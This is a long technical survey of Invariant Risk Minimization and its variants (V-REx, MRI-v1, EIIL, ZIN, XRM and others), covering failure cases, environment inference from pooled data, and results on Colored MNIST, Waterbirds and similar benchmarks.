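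The formula for b² also shows why the original Colored MNIST settings did not expose the problem. It has a solution only if s is above 0.71, meaning shape is wrong less than 14.6% of the time, but in Colored MNIST shape is wrong 25% of the time.

V-REx avoids this particular failure. For a weighted sum of the two bits, the part of the risk that depends on the environment is bc(as − 1). If b is not zero, the risks are equal only when a = 1.25, and the risk is then at least 0.28. The shape rule also has equal risks across environments, but at a lower value of 0.18, so V-REx with a very large λ returns the shape rule.

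The failure affects the predictors' confidence more than their decisions. All three predictors in the table put more weight on shape than on colour, so they give the same yes-or-no answers and are right 90% of the time. But a doctor who acts on the stated probability would still be misled.

The failure is also milder in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method on an image version of the example, and IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. For each method, the network that did best on the training objective was about as bad on the test as always guessing zero. IRMv1 was more clearly worse than ERM when the network processed the greyscale digit and the overall colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

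Even the original IRM problem can have a poor solution when the training environments reveal all the right invariances. Another example from the same paper has two features, each of which can be −1, 0 or +1. Given either feature alone, the average label is 0.3 times that feature. The combination of the two is not invariant, so IRM has to use only one. The first feature is zero, and so uninformative, a third of the time in every environment. The second is zero less often in every training environment, so it gives a lower training risk and IRM uses it. If the second feature were almost always zero in a new environment, its risk would approach 0.50, the risk of always guessing zero, while the first feature's risk would stay at 0.47.

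Requiring the label and the representation to have the same joint distribution in every environment would select the first feature here. Kamath and colleagues note that this requirement is too strict in general, because it cannot be met whenever the overall frequency of the label changes between environments.

### Comparing predictions given the label

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the gap between IRM and IRMv1 to the way IRM compares environments. It does so only indirectly, by requiring the predictor to satisfy an equation in each one. This works in the original version because all the equations share a common term, the prediction itself. For squared loss, the IRMv1 equation is E[fY] = E[f²], and both sides can change from one environment to the next, so a rule can satisfy the equation in each environment without being invariant.

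*Mirror-reflected IRM* (MRI) requires the average prediction given the label to be the same in every environment, whereas IRM requires this of the average label given the prediction. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires E[fY] to be equal in all environments. In the two-bit model, E[fY] = as + bc, so if c differs between two environments, E[fY] can be equal in both only when b is zero. MRI-v1 therefore finds the shape rule in the example where IRMv1 fails.

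For linear predictors, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all the spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and the environments are in general position. Unlike the threshold for IRM, this result does not assume normally distributed features. Unequal noise does not complicate it as it does for IRM, because MRI-v1 uses only averages. With fewer environments, MRI-v1 can still keep spurious features. For example, the sum of two spurious features with means (2, 0) and (0, 2), which passed IRM's test, also passes MRI-v1's.

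MRI requires the distributions of the label and of the stable features to be the same in every environment. The three-variable model violates this requirement. Its stable rule Ŷ = X₁ has E[fY] = 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so MRI-v1 rejects it. The only linear rules that pass are multiples of X₂ − 2X₁, which is uncorrelated with Y, so the best of them always predicts zero. MRI therefore works on some problems where IRMv1 fails, but it fails on the example that IRM was designed to solve.

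The experiments used three image problems:

- *Shape-texture* images consist of two overlaid wave patterns. The orientation of the coarse wave is the stable feature and that of the fine wave is the spurious one.
- The original Colored MNIST.
- A second version of Colored MNIST in which shape is right 90% of the time, while colour is right 100% and 80% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

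The table gives test risk and test accuracy. "Penalty" is the usual way of adding the constraint to the loss, and "Lagrangian" is a different training procedure, explained at the end of this section. The oracle is ERM trained on data in which the spurious feature carries no information.

| Method | Shape-texture | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.47, 86% | 0.58, 74% | 0.24, 94% |
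| ERM | 1.16, 50% | 1.44, 10% | 0.73, 80% |
| IRMv1, penalty | 0.69, 52% | 0.69, 23% | 0.69, 52% |
| IRMv1, Lagrangian | 0.51, 77% | 0.69, 66% | 0.47, 91% |
| MRI-v1, penalty | 0.46, 85% | 0.66, 63% | 0.40, 86% |
| MRI-v1, Lagrangian | 0.47, 86% | 0.64, 65% | 0.29, 90% |

With Lagrangian training, MRI-v1 has a lower test risk than IRMv1 on all three problems, but higher accuracy only on shape-texture. Accuracy does not show the difference on the two versions of Colored MNIST because, as in the two-bit example, a rule that weights shape more than colour makes the same decisions as a rule that ignores colour. Test accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is invariant. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) addresses this problem by comparing IRM variants on calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities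 match the observed frequencies.

MRI's advantage did not extend to photographs. On two-class versions of two photo benchmarks, its accuracy was lower than ERM's (71% against 75% on VLCS, and 36% against 39% on Terra Incognita), although its test risk was also lower on both. Huh and Baidya attribute the lack of improvement to environments that hardly overlap, since they differ in image style or natural background.

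### Invariant near the training data, ERM elsewhere

Overlap matters because a non-linear network can behave differently in different regions of its input. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to build a predictor that looks invariant in training but is not. They still assume normally distributed stable and spurious features, but now let the input be any function of these features that a network could in principle invert.

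The construction has three steps:

1. Draw a ball around the average of the spurious features for each label in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all the examples there.
2. Inside the balls, use only the stable features.
3. Outside them, use all the features, as ERM would.

With 100 spurious features, each with noise of variance 1, a typical example lies about 10 units from its environment's average. If the balls have radius 14, the theorem's bound implies that fewer than ten training examples in a million fall outside them. On the examples inside, the predictor is identical to the best invariant one.

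The IRMv1 penalty on this predictor is tiny because it shrinks roughly with the square of the share of examples outside the balls. The reduction in risk from using the spurious features on those examples shrinks only in proportion to that share. In high dimensions, this predictor can therefore have a lower penalised loss than the invariant one even when λ is very large. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that telling the two predictors apart would take exponentially many samples. Their results extend to penalties on differences in risk, such as the one in V-REx, because the two predictors have almost the same risks.

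Suppose the averages in a new environment differ from every training average by two standard deviations in each feature. The new averages are then 20 units from every training average, and a typical new example is about 22 units from the centre of any ball, so nearly every test example falls outside the balls and gets the ERM prediction. If the spurious correlations have also reversed strongly enough, then by the theorem the error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction for test examples that land inside a ball. This bound assumes that the average ERM rule works reasonably well in each training environment.

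This failure requires test data in places where the training data had almost none. An exact mirror image of one training environment would not cause it, because the positive examples would fall where that environment's negative examples had been, inside a ball, and the predictor would use the stable features. Kamath and colleagues make the related point that the example depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

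The theorem shows that the IRM objective permits such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find it. A trained network probably doesn't learn balls around its data, but nothing in particular keeps its predictions independent of background colour in parts of the input space where it had no training examples. More environments help only if they cover those parts. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that once the training environments cover all the conditions of interest, ERM should do about as well as IRM.

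### Overlap and the information bottleneck

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) ask how training and new environments must overlap to guarantee good performance in the new ones. They define overlap by the *support* of a distribution, the region where its density is positive. In linear regression, the original IRM guarantee needs no overlap, because a line fitted on one range of inputs also gives predictions on every other range. Classification is harder, however, because many boundaries can fit the same training data. If every cow in training has a shape score below 2 and every camel a score above 5, any boundary between 2 and 5 fits, so the data don't determine how to label an animal with a score of 3. Ahuja and colleagues prove that without suitable overlap no classification algorithm can guarantee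 good performance in the new environments.

Even with overlap in the stable features, invariance may not be enough. They illustrate this with a case in which the stable feature determines the label completely. The label is 1 when the stable feature is 1 and 0 when it is 0. The spurious feature is also 0 or 1, and it matches the stable one more than half the time, at a rate that varies between environments. Consider a classifier that answers 1 when

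stable + 0.5 × spurious ≥ 0.75.

The classifier makes no errors in any training environment. If the loss is the error rate, no other classifier on the same features does better, so IRM's constraint holds. This remains true with infinitely many environments of this kind. But if the spurious feature later takes the value 2, the classifier predicts 1 even when the stable feature is 0.

People label most image datasets by looking at the object itself, so Ahuja and colleagues expect this case to be common. They cite a version of Colored MNIST in which the digit fully determines the label. IRM did no better than ERM on that version, although it did better on the original, which has noisy labels.

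The repair adds an *information bottleneck*, a preference for representations that carry as little information as possible while still predicting well. In the example, suppose the spurious feature matches the stable one 90% of the time. A representation of the stable feature alone then carries 1 bit of information, while the weighted sum above can take four values and carries about 1.47 bits. Both allow perfect prediction, so the bottleneck favours the stable feature alone.

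Information-bottleneck IRM combines this preference with the IRM constraint, so it still needs environment labels. Information-bottleneck ERM drops the IRM constraint and can work on pooled data, but it has no guarantee when the stable features carry only part of the information about the label and the spurious features leave their training range at test time. In that case, Ahuja and colleagues list a guarantee only for information-bottleneck IRM, provided the stable features stay within their own training range.

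These assumptions don't fully answer Rosenfeld and colleagues' objection. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so their environments formally share the same support, even though almost no examples fall where the predictor fails. A guarantee based on shared support can therefore hold with unlimited data but be of little use with a finite sample.

The experimental evidence is mixed too. Ahuja and colleagues report that the combined method works on a set of linear test problems and several real datasets. Huh and Baidya tested it with 50 random settings on their shape-texture images and found it much worse than MRI. But they drew both of its penalty weights from the range 100 to 100,000, where ordinary IRMv1 often collapses, so the combined method's poor results may come partly from the training procedure.

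### When the network has memorised the labels

Long training shrinks both penalties on Colored MNIST even under ERM, because a large network can fit every training label without becoming invariant. Suppose the network's output is within 0.01 of the label on every training example in the two-bit model. Each IRMv1 slope is then at most about 0.01, so the IRMv1 penalty for two environments is at most about 0.0002, compared with 0.0098 for the plain colour rule. The risks are at most 0.00005, so their variance, which is the V-REx penalty, is below one billionth. Once the fit is exact, both penalties are zero and a larger λ cannot help.

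The network may still depend on colour for new images, because it could have learned "follow the colour" plus a list of exceptions. Of the 50,000 training images in Colored MNIST, colour predicts the wrong label for about 7,500 and shape for about 12,500, so following colour leaves fewer exceptions to memorise. More environments with the same problem would only add to the list.

Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this risk in their original paper. When the stable features determine the label, the best invariant predictor has zero error in every environment, so zero training error is not in itself a problem. But if a spurious relation is simpler to represent than the stable one, gradient descent tends to learn the spurious one. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the same tendency when there are fewer examples than input dimensions. Many solutions then have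 zero training error, and those that gradient descent tends to find work well on more data of the same kind but rely on the spurious correlations.

In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) show that the problem is not specific to gradient descent. Their model has a stable direction and a spurious direction in a space with many more dimensions than training examples. The strength of the spurious direction, θ, can range from −1 to 1. θ is 1 in the first training environment and another fixed value in the second. The learning algorithm knows which environment each example came from.

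They prove that there are settings of this model in which three things hold, each with probability at least 99%:

- An algorithm that does not insist on fitting every example finds a classifier with low error for every θ.
- Some classifiers separate all the training data correctly with a clear margin.
- Any algorithm that returns such a classifier has an error of at least 50% for some θ.

This happens because, in many dimensions, the noise in one example is nearly unrelated to the noise in any other. To classify every training example correctly with a margin, a classifier must therefore add part of each example to its weights. Each example from the first environment also adds some of the spurious direction, and these contributions add up across many examples. If the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the stable one, they dominate.

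The stable direction also separates the training data, so an invariant classifier with zero training error exists. But no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the many misleading classifiers that fit equally well.

The theorem concerns linear classifiers and shows that bad settings exist, not that every large model is in one. If the two environments are equally large and the classifier has the largest margin the theorem covers, the result requires θ in the second environment to be above about −0.01, so the spurious correlation there must be absent or point the same way as in the first. This leaves open the favourable case where the correlation clearly reverses and examples from the second environment can cancel those from the first. When the second environment is very small compared with the first, the result can hold for every θ.

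These results favour methods that stop before they fit every training label. Wald and colleagues propose a two-stage algorithm that does this and prove that it works in their theoretical model. They support the proof with experiments on simulated data and Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds on land and water backgrounds. In their simulations, several popular methods for removing spurious features fitted all the training data when the model was large enough.

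### Bayesian, sparse and extrapolated versions

Bayesian IRM (2022) addresses uncertainty from small samples. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* describes the method as replacing the single best classifier in each environment with a probability distribution over classifiers, conditioned on the features and labels observed there. If the features are invariant, these distributions should agree across environments.

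The two-bit model shows why this could help. With shape wrong 25% of the time and only 100 examples per environment, the estimated best weight on shape has a standard error of about 0.09. Estimates of 0.45 in one environment and 0.55 in another are therefore compatible with the same true weight of 0.5. A method that compares point estimates would treat the gap as a violation, but the two probability distributions would overlap heavily, which should make the penalty less sensitive to noise. It would probably not help after full memorisation, because the fitted outputs then match the labels in every environment, and the distributions agree even if the features are not invariant.

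Sparse IRM (2022) tries to prevent memorisation by limiting what the network can use. *RELand* (2023), which applies IRM to estimating landmine risk, describes Sparse IRM as learning a random mask that filters out spurious features. An earlier approach from 2021 prunes a trained network to look for a smaller, invariant one inside it. If the remaining network is too small to memorise the labels, the training risks stay above zero and the penalties can still distinguish stable features from spurious ones. But the mask could also remove a stable feature that is hard to learn and leave a simple spurious one. *RELand* avoids the pruning step by starting with a compact model with a single mask over its input features, which is practical for a medium-sized table of measurements but less so for photographs.

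*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) applies the idea behind V-REx to IRMv1 by extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty across the data distributions, to imitate a more diverse set of environments. It reports improvements on small structural equation models and on large networks. The method still needs environment labels, because it starts from each environment's separate penalty. It also seems unlikely to repair the two-bit failure described above. The rule that uses colour has zero slope at every colour error rate, so extrapolating to a new rate gives zero again. Extrapolation also gives zero once a network has memorised all its labels, so any benefit in large networks has to come earlier in training.

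### Getting stuck during training

Training can fail even when the objective has a good solution. The table of MRI results shows one such failure, in which the network collapses towards the zero predictor when λ is large. IRMv1 with an ordinary penalty has a test risk of 0.69 on all three problems, the cross-entropy of assigning each label a probability of 50%. On the original Colored MNIST its accuracy was 23%, so the network's outputs were close to zero but their signs still mostly followed the colour.

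Huh and Baidya also studied a linear version of the shape-texture problem, where it is possible to list all the solutions. IRMv1's two equations have four:

- zero weight on both features;
- a weight of 0.75 on the stable feature only, which is the right answer;
- a weight of 0.67 on the stable feature and 0.24 on the spurious one;
- a weight of 0.67 on the stable feature and −0.24 on the spurious one.

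The third has a lower training risk than the right answer. With λ = 50,000, the solution training reached depended on the starting weights, and most runs did not reach the right one. Requiring the two slopes only to be equal, rather than both zero, did not help, because a solution that uses the spurious feature still had the lower training risk. MRI-v1 has a single linear constraint here, so the problem has one minimum, and training reached it from every starting point.

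*Augmented Lagrangian training* makes such large penalties unnecessary. If g is the list of constraint violations, such as the IRMv1 slopes, it minimises

average risk + λ‖g‖² + ν · g,

where ν is a list of multipliers, one for each constraint. After each step the procedure adjusts ν in proportion to the remaining violations, so a small violation that persists attracts more and more pressure.

Suppose, for example, that we want to minimise (x − 1)² subject to x = 0. With a penalty of 10x², the minimum is at x = 0.09, and only a much larger penalty would bring it close to zero. If we keep this penalty and add a multiplier, x falls to 0.008 after the multiplier's first update and to less than 0.001 after its second.

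In Huh and Baidya's experiments, this allowed penalty weights of 1 to 10 instead of 10,000. IRMv1's test accuracy rose from 23% to 66% on Colored MNIST and from 52% to 91% on the second version, so much of its poor performance on these problems comes from how people train it. Its test risk still remained well above the oracle's, and a better optimiser cannot fix an objective that gives a wrong solution the lower loss.

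IRM games change the problem so that no penalty is needed. Each environment has its own classifier, and the prediction uses the average of these classifiers. They take turns, each adjusting to lower the risk in its own environment while the others stay fixed. Training stops when none can improve. Any single classifier could have moved the average anywhere, so the average is then the best classifier in every environment, which is exactly the IRM constraint.

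In the original two-bit model, the best average weight on shape is 0.5 in both environments, so the two classifiers can reach a stable point using shape alone. With colour alone, the best average weight is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, and the classifiers move steadily further apart unless their weights are limited. The method therefore removes the need to choose λ but makes a stable point difficult to reach.

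*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) proposes BLOC-IRM, which trains a single shared predictor instead of one for each environment. It also points out that researchers usually train IRM on Colored MNIST with very large batches. These give nearly noiseless gradients, so training cannot escape from a bad local solution, and the paper reports that this leaves significant room for improvement. With smaller batches, however, noise inflates the squared slopes unless the penalty uses two independent batches.

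Starting from useful features, such as those learned by ERM pretraining, also helps. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* goes further and builds a varied set of features before applying the penalty. This works only if the initial features include the stable one. If pretraining learns only colour, the penalised model can only use colour or predict a constant.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* changes the penalty. Total variation measures how much a function changes over a range, and the paper shows that IRM's squared-slope penalty is one form of it. The paper proposes using the absolute size of the slopes instead, a form long used in image processing to remove noise without blurring sharp edges. The new penalty still requires data divided into environments. It is also still zero wherever all the slopes are zero, so it cannot reject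 the colour-using rule from the two-bit example or a predictor that has memorised its labels.

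## Can useful environments be inferred from one pooled dataset?

Nearly all the repairs above need environment labels, which many datasets lack. Several methods therefore try to recover environments from the pooled examples. They learn a partition of the data, treat each part as an environment, and apply IRM, V-REx or a similar method. A random partition would be useless, so they look for one in which some feature's relation to the label differs sharply between the parts.

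### Searching for the split that most violates the penalty

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed the best-known method, EIIL. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible, then use them to assign each example to one environment.
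3. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments, using IRMv1 or another method that needs environment labels.

Step 2 keeps the model fixed and changes the environments to increase the penalty, which ordinary IRM reduces by changing the model while the environments stay fixed.

In the two-bit model, this search separates the examples where colour matches the label from those where it does not. Colour is wrong for 15% of the pooled data and shape for 25%, and the reference model is the colour rule f = 0.7 × colour. Each example contributes f² − fY to the slope that IRMv1 penalises. This contribution is −0.21 when colour is right and 1.19 when it is wrong, and the contributions cancel over the whole pool. The slopes in the two environments are largest when one environment has all the negative contributions and the other has all the positive ones.

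More generally, for a two-class model with cross-entropy loss, an example's contribution is negative when the model classifies it correctly and positive when it does not. Step 2 therefore amounts to separating the reference model's mistakes from its correct answers. Creager and colleagues also tried a simpler heuristic that made exactly this split in practice. It reached 69.0% on Colored MNIST, compared with 68.4% for the gradient-based search.

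Inferred environments can differ more from each other than the real ones do. In Colored MNIST, the chance that a green digit has a given label differs by 10 percentage points between the two original training environments. Splitting the pooled data by whether colour matches the label increases that difference to 100 points.

### What the experiments found

The table gives the main results from Creager and colleagues. The scores for Waterbirds and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, are for the group of examples where the model does worst. The final step for these two datasets used group DRO, a form of robust optimisation that minimises the worst group's loss.

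| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | Method given real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO) |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO) |
| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | – |

The Colored MNIST runs used the original IRM settings, which Arjovsky's group had tuned on the test environment. EIIL's lead over IRM was also smaller in two later comparisons. Lin and colleagues measured 67.2% for EIIL and 66.4% for IRM, and *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) reports 68.0% and 67.5%. The second paper also reports that EIIL can learn invariant features with data from only one of the environments. This is consistent with the proof that IRM learns nothing extra from one environment, because EIIL adds an assumption about which feature the reference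 model uses.

On Waterbirds, the reference model worked better after one pass through the data than after longer training. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because a network learns backgrounds first. Longer training also has a simpler problem, which is that ERM eventually classifies every training image correctly, leaving no errors to use for separating the images into environments.

The CivilComments result is weaker evidence than it looks. Creager and colleagues chose the reference model by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and the chosen model predicted the same class for every comment. It therefore misclassified all the comments in the other class, so the inferred environments matched the labels. IRM has no solution for such a split. Group DRO can still use it to balance the losses on toxic and harmless comments, which may explain the 5.4-point gain without any discovery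 of spurious features.

The task in Adult-Confounded is to predict from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. The experimenters resampled the records so that race and sex strongly predict the label in training, but the relationship reverses at test time. In a test of which parts of EIIL mattered, the full method reached 79.8% accuracy, and IRM with random environments reached 17.6%. Using the inferred environments without the IRM penalty gave 69.2%, so most of the improvement over ERM came from weighting the environments equally in the loss, which gives examples in the smaller one more influence. The experimenters chose every method's settings using 20 trials on the test data.

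### What the reference model must get wrong

EIIL depends on a reference model that relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST, which sets how often shape gives the wrong label. With noise above 20%, ERM followed colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. Below 10%, ERM followed shape and did well, while EIIL failed. The reference model's mistakes were then the images whose shape did not match the label, so putting them in their own environment made shape look unstable. EIIL worked at every noise level when its reference model was hand-coded to use only colour.

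With two spurious features, the search can fail even if the reference model relies on both. Suppose the two-bit model also includes a scanner mark that, like colour, is wrong 15% of the time. The ERM rule then follows colour and the mark when they agree, and shape when they disagree. This rule is wrong on 8.6% of the examples. Shape is wrong on 80% of these mistakes but only 20% of the other examples, a gap of 60 points. The gap is 53 points for both colour and the mark. Shape, the stable feature, therefore varies most between the inferred environments, because the reference model relies on it when colour and the mark disagree.

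### Two rival splits of the same data

A better reference model would not solve the underlying problem. The pooled two-bit data can be split by whether colour matches the label, which makes shape perfectly stable, or by whether shape matches the label, which makes colour perfectly stable. The table gives the IRMv1 risk and penalty, summed over the two parts of each split, for the rules that were best on the pooled data.

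| Predictor | Split by colour match: risk | Penalty | Split by shape match: risk | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only, c = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Colour only, c = 0.7 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 0.51 | 0 |
| ERM, both bits | 1.15 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.006 |

IRM selects shape after the first split and colour after the second. The penalty is hardly needed, because the rule it selects also has the lowest risk. The two parts of a split count equally, so a bit that is always right in one part and always wrong in the other carries no information when averaged over both.

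Neither the size of the penalty nor the fit to the data shows which split is right. Lin and colleagues' two processes produce the same pool, but colour would be the spurious bit under the first and the stable bit under the second. The first split has the larger penalties only because colour is the stronger predictor in the pool, which is true under both processes.

Lin and colleagues also ran EIIL on their version of Colored MNIST in which colour is stable. EIIL learned to use shape, and its test accuracy was 17.8%, compared with 80.1% for ERM.

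They also prove an impossibility result, which shows that the obstacle in the two-bit data is general. For any process that generates the pooled data, another process generates the same distribution of inputs and labels but has a different set of invariant features, including some that were spurious under the first.

More data would not help either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that, in a model with normally distributed features, no sample size is enough to identify the stable features if the average spurious features for each label are the same in every environment. Data without environment labels amount to one environment, so they meet this condition automatically.

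### Using time, place or other side information

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, restricts which splits the search may consider. It uses an extra variable Z, such as the time or place of each observation. A function ρ(Z) assigns each example to one of K environments, possibly in fractions, and examples with the same Z must get the same assignment. ZIN learns this function together with the predictor:

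minimise over w and Φ the maximum over ρ and w₁, …, w_K of

R(w ∘ Φ) + λ Σ_k [R_k(w ∘ Φ) − R_k(w_k ∘ Φ)].

R_k is the part of the average risk that comes from environment k. The bracketed term is how much a classifier w_k trained for that environment alone improves on the shared classifier w. It is zero for every k if w is the best classifier in every environment. The search over ρ finds the split with the largest improvement, while Φ is adjusted to make even that improvement small.

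Suppose Z is the year, and colour is wrong 20% of the time in early years and 10% in later ones. ZIN can separate early images from late ones, but it cannot separate images by whether colour matches the label, because the year is not enough to determine that for a single image. If colour were the stable bit instead, how often shape is wrong would change between the same years. Z therefore contains the information that distinguishes the two processes.

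The guarantee for ZIN applies the two conditions for useful environments, described earlier, to the splits that Z allows. Let H(Y | A) be the lowest cross-entropy loss that a predictor can achieve from the information A:

- For the invariant features X_v and every split ρ, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v).
- For each spurious feature X_s, some split ρ makes H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) smaller than H(Y | X_s) by at least a fixed amount.

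The theorem covers selecting features from a list, given a rich enough class of predictors and a λ within a suitable range. If λ is too small, spurious features remain, and if it is too large, the penalty can exclude useful ones. A separate extension covers linear combinations of features, but neither result guarantees anything for features that a deep network has to learn.

The first condition rules out any Z that directly causes the label or results from it. It also rules out methods that, like EIIL, can assign each example to any environment, because they could split the examples by label, which would make even the invariant features look unstable.

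In a simulation with time as Z, a stable feature predicted the label correctly 80% or 90% of the time throughout. A spurious feature predicted it correctly 99.9% of the time in the first half and less often in the second. The table gives average accuracy over four test environments.

| Stable feature right | Spurious feature right, training average | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with true environments |
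|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 75.4% | 38.4% | 87.5% | 87.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 68.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| 90% | 95% | 60.6% | 62.0% | 83.7% | 84.0% |
| 80% | 85% | 59.7% | 64.9% | 77.9% | 78.0% |
| 80% | 90% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| 80% | 95% | 52.9% | 70.1% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

EIIL beats ERM only where the spurious feature is clearly the better predictor in training. ZIN does not show this pattern, and it stays within half a point of IRM trained on the true environments.

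The results on real data also depend on the choice of Z:

- *House prices.* The training houses date from 1900 to 1950 and the test houses from the next fifty years. With the year of construction as Z, ZIN had a mean squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ERM, 0.96 for EIIL and 0.45 for IRM on five ten-year environments.
- *Smiling faces.* In a set of celebrity photographs chosen so that gender predicts smiling, ERM's worst test accuracy was 47.6%. ZIN reached 47.6% with one other attribute as Z, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, while IRM with the gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones, which a smile may well make more visible, so the first condition probably does not hold exactly.
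- *Land cover.* The task is to classify land from satellite data, with Africa as the test region. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, against 64.8% for EIIL and 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower figure for climate to the fact that climate itself helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

Two total-variation methods build on ZIN. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* keeps the search over splits and changes the form of the penalty. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) also learns the penalty weight λ. A second set of parameters raises λ where the penalty is large, while the feature extractor is trained to lower the total loss. The paper reports better results than the earlier total-variation method in most situations. Both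 methods still need an informative Z when environment labels are missing, because raising λ has no effect where the penalty is zero.

### Clustering and other substitutes for labels

Some methods are presented as needing neither environment labels nor side information. The impossibility result implies that each must rely on an assumption about the data or about how a model learns.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, alternate between clustering the data and selecting features. The method first fits several prediction rules at once and groups the examples by which rule fits them best. It then treats the groups as environments and selects features whose relation to the label is stable across them. Each later round clusters the examples using the features rejected in the previous round.

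They argue that inferring environments can improve even on real environment labels. In their example, photographs of cats and dogs come from two environments. Water indicates a cat 90% of the time in both, while the link between the photographer's signature and the animal reverses from one to the other. Comparing the two environments therefore shows that the signature is unreliable, but not that the background is. Dividing each environment further, by whether the background matches the usual animal, would show that both are unreliable.

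Instead of using environment labels, the method assumes that spurious relations vary more between the hidden sources than the stable relation does. Liu and colleagues state this in terms of information, requiring the stable features to add at least as much to a prediction carried over from one source to another as to a prediction within a single source. They prove that if either half of the procedure has the right answer, the other half can find it too, but this does not guarantee that the loop reaches that answer from a bad start. On the pooled two-bit data, for instance, the best pair of narrow clusters is "label equals colour" and "label is the opposite of colour", regardless of which bit is stable.

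In one of their simulations, 95% of the 2,000 training examples came from one source and 5% from a source with the opposite spurious correlation. The largest error over ten test environments was 0.465 for their method, 0.472 for IRM with labels, 0.608 for ERM and 0.613 for EIIL. Their method's largest error was 0.577 when it made only one pass through the loop, so repetition helped. The full method also did best in 16 of 18 test environments built from insurance, income and house-price data. But in Lin and colleagues' simulation with time, it was no better than guessing, with 50% accuracy in every setting.

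In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Yong and colleagues (2023) look for a substitute for Z within the input. Their method, TIVA, learns the partition from attributes that are independent of the label. This could work if, for example, the brightness of a photograph is unrelated to the animal in it but reveals which camera took it. The two-bit data contain no such attribute, since both bits predict the label.

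*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) also uses mistakes, but does not need to stop the reference model early. It trains two classifiers, each on a random half of the data, and tests each on the other half. During training, each classifier also copies the other's confident mistakes, which strengthens any reliance on spurious features. The final mistakes define the environments. The paper reports that methods performed as well with these environments as with human annotations. Like EIIL, XRM assumes that the mistakes come from spurious features. Two classifiers that both follow colour would produce the same split whether colour was spurious or stable.

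*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) likewise infers environments without manual labels. It assumes that some input features are equally informative about the label in every environment, while others vary. By itself, this assumption fits both two-bit processes, so a method would also need some way to choose which bit to treat as varying.

The problem is easier when each example is a long series of measurements, because the series can reveal a good deal about the conditions that produced it. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) infers which environment each trajectory came from, such as the recorded motion of a physical system, without knowing how many environments there are. Its method chooses the assignments and the model together to minimise prediction error, whereas EIIL and ZIN choose the split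 with the largest penalty. In place of environment labels, it relies on the assumption that each trajectory belongs to a single environment.

### What an inferred partition can replace

An inferred partition can recover lost environment labels if something in the data tracks the original conditions. It can also expose a spurious feature that is equally reliable in every real environment. For example, if a scanner mark is wrong 15% of the time in every hospital, IRM would treat it as invariant, but separating the images where the mark fails would show that it is dispensable. Someone would first have to suspect the mark, because separating the images where shape fails would discard shape, which is the stable feature.

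Splitting a pooled dataset into environments cannot make up for missing counterexamples. If every cow in the data stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background predicts the label perfectly however the data is split.

Checking a constructed partition is also difficult. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) tests whether the input features carry information about the environment, with a threshold of 0.05 nats (a unit of information) for the most informative feature. Its environments come from batch numbers in one dataset and from a statistical partition of the inputs in another. The test suits environments that should differ in their inputs, but it does not measure whether a spurious relation changes between them. In the two-bit model, each bit is +1 half the time in both true environments, so neither bit carries information about the environment. These environments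 would fail the test, although IRM and V-REx can use them to find the stable feature.

Data from one real environment would be more informative. Creager and colleagues suggest choosing the reference model with validation data that contain the kind of change expected at test time. In the two-bit model, one could train a predictor on each of the rival splits and compare the predictors in a new environment. If colour is wrong 30% of the time there, the colour rule's accuracy falls from 85% to 70%, while the shape rule's stays at 75%. A few hundred labelled examples would be enough to detect that drop.

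## Do IRM and V-REx beat ordinary training on realistic data?

IRM and V-REx mostly do not beat ordinary training (ERM) on the standard image benchmarks. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine training methods under the same conditions and found that none beat ERM by a significant margin. Both had co-written the original IRM paper, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

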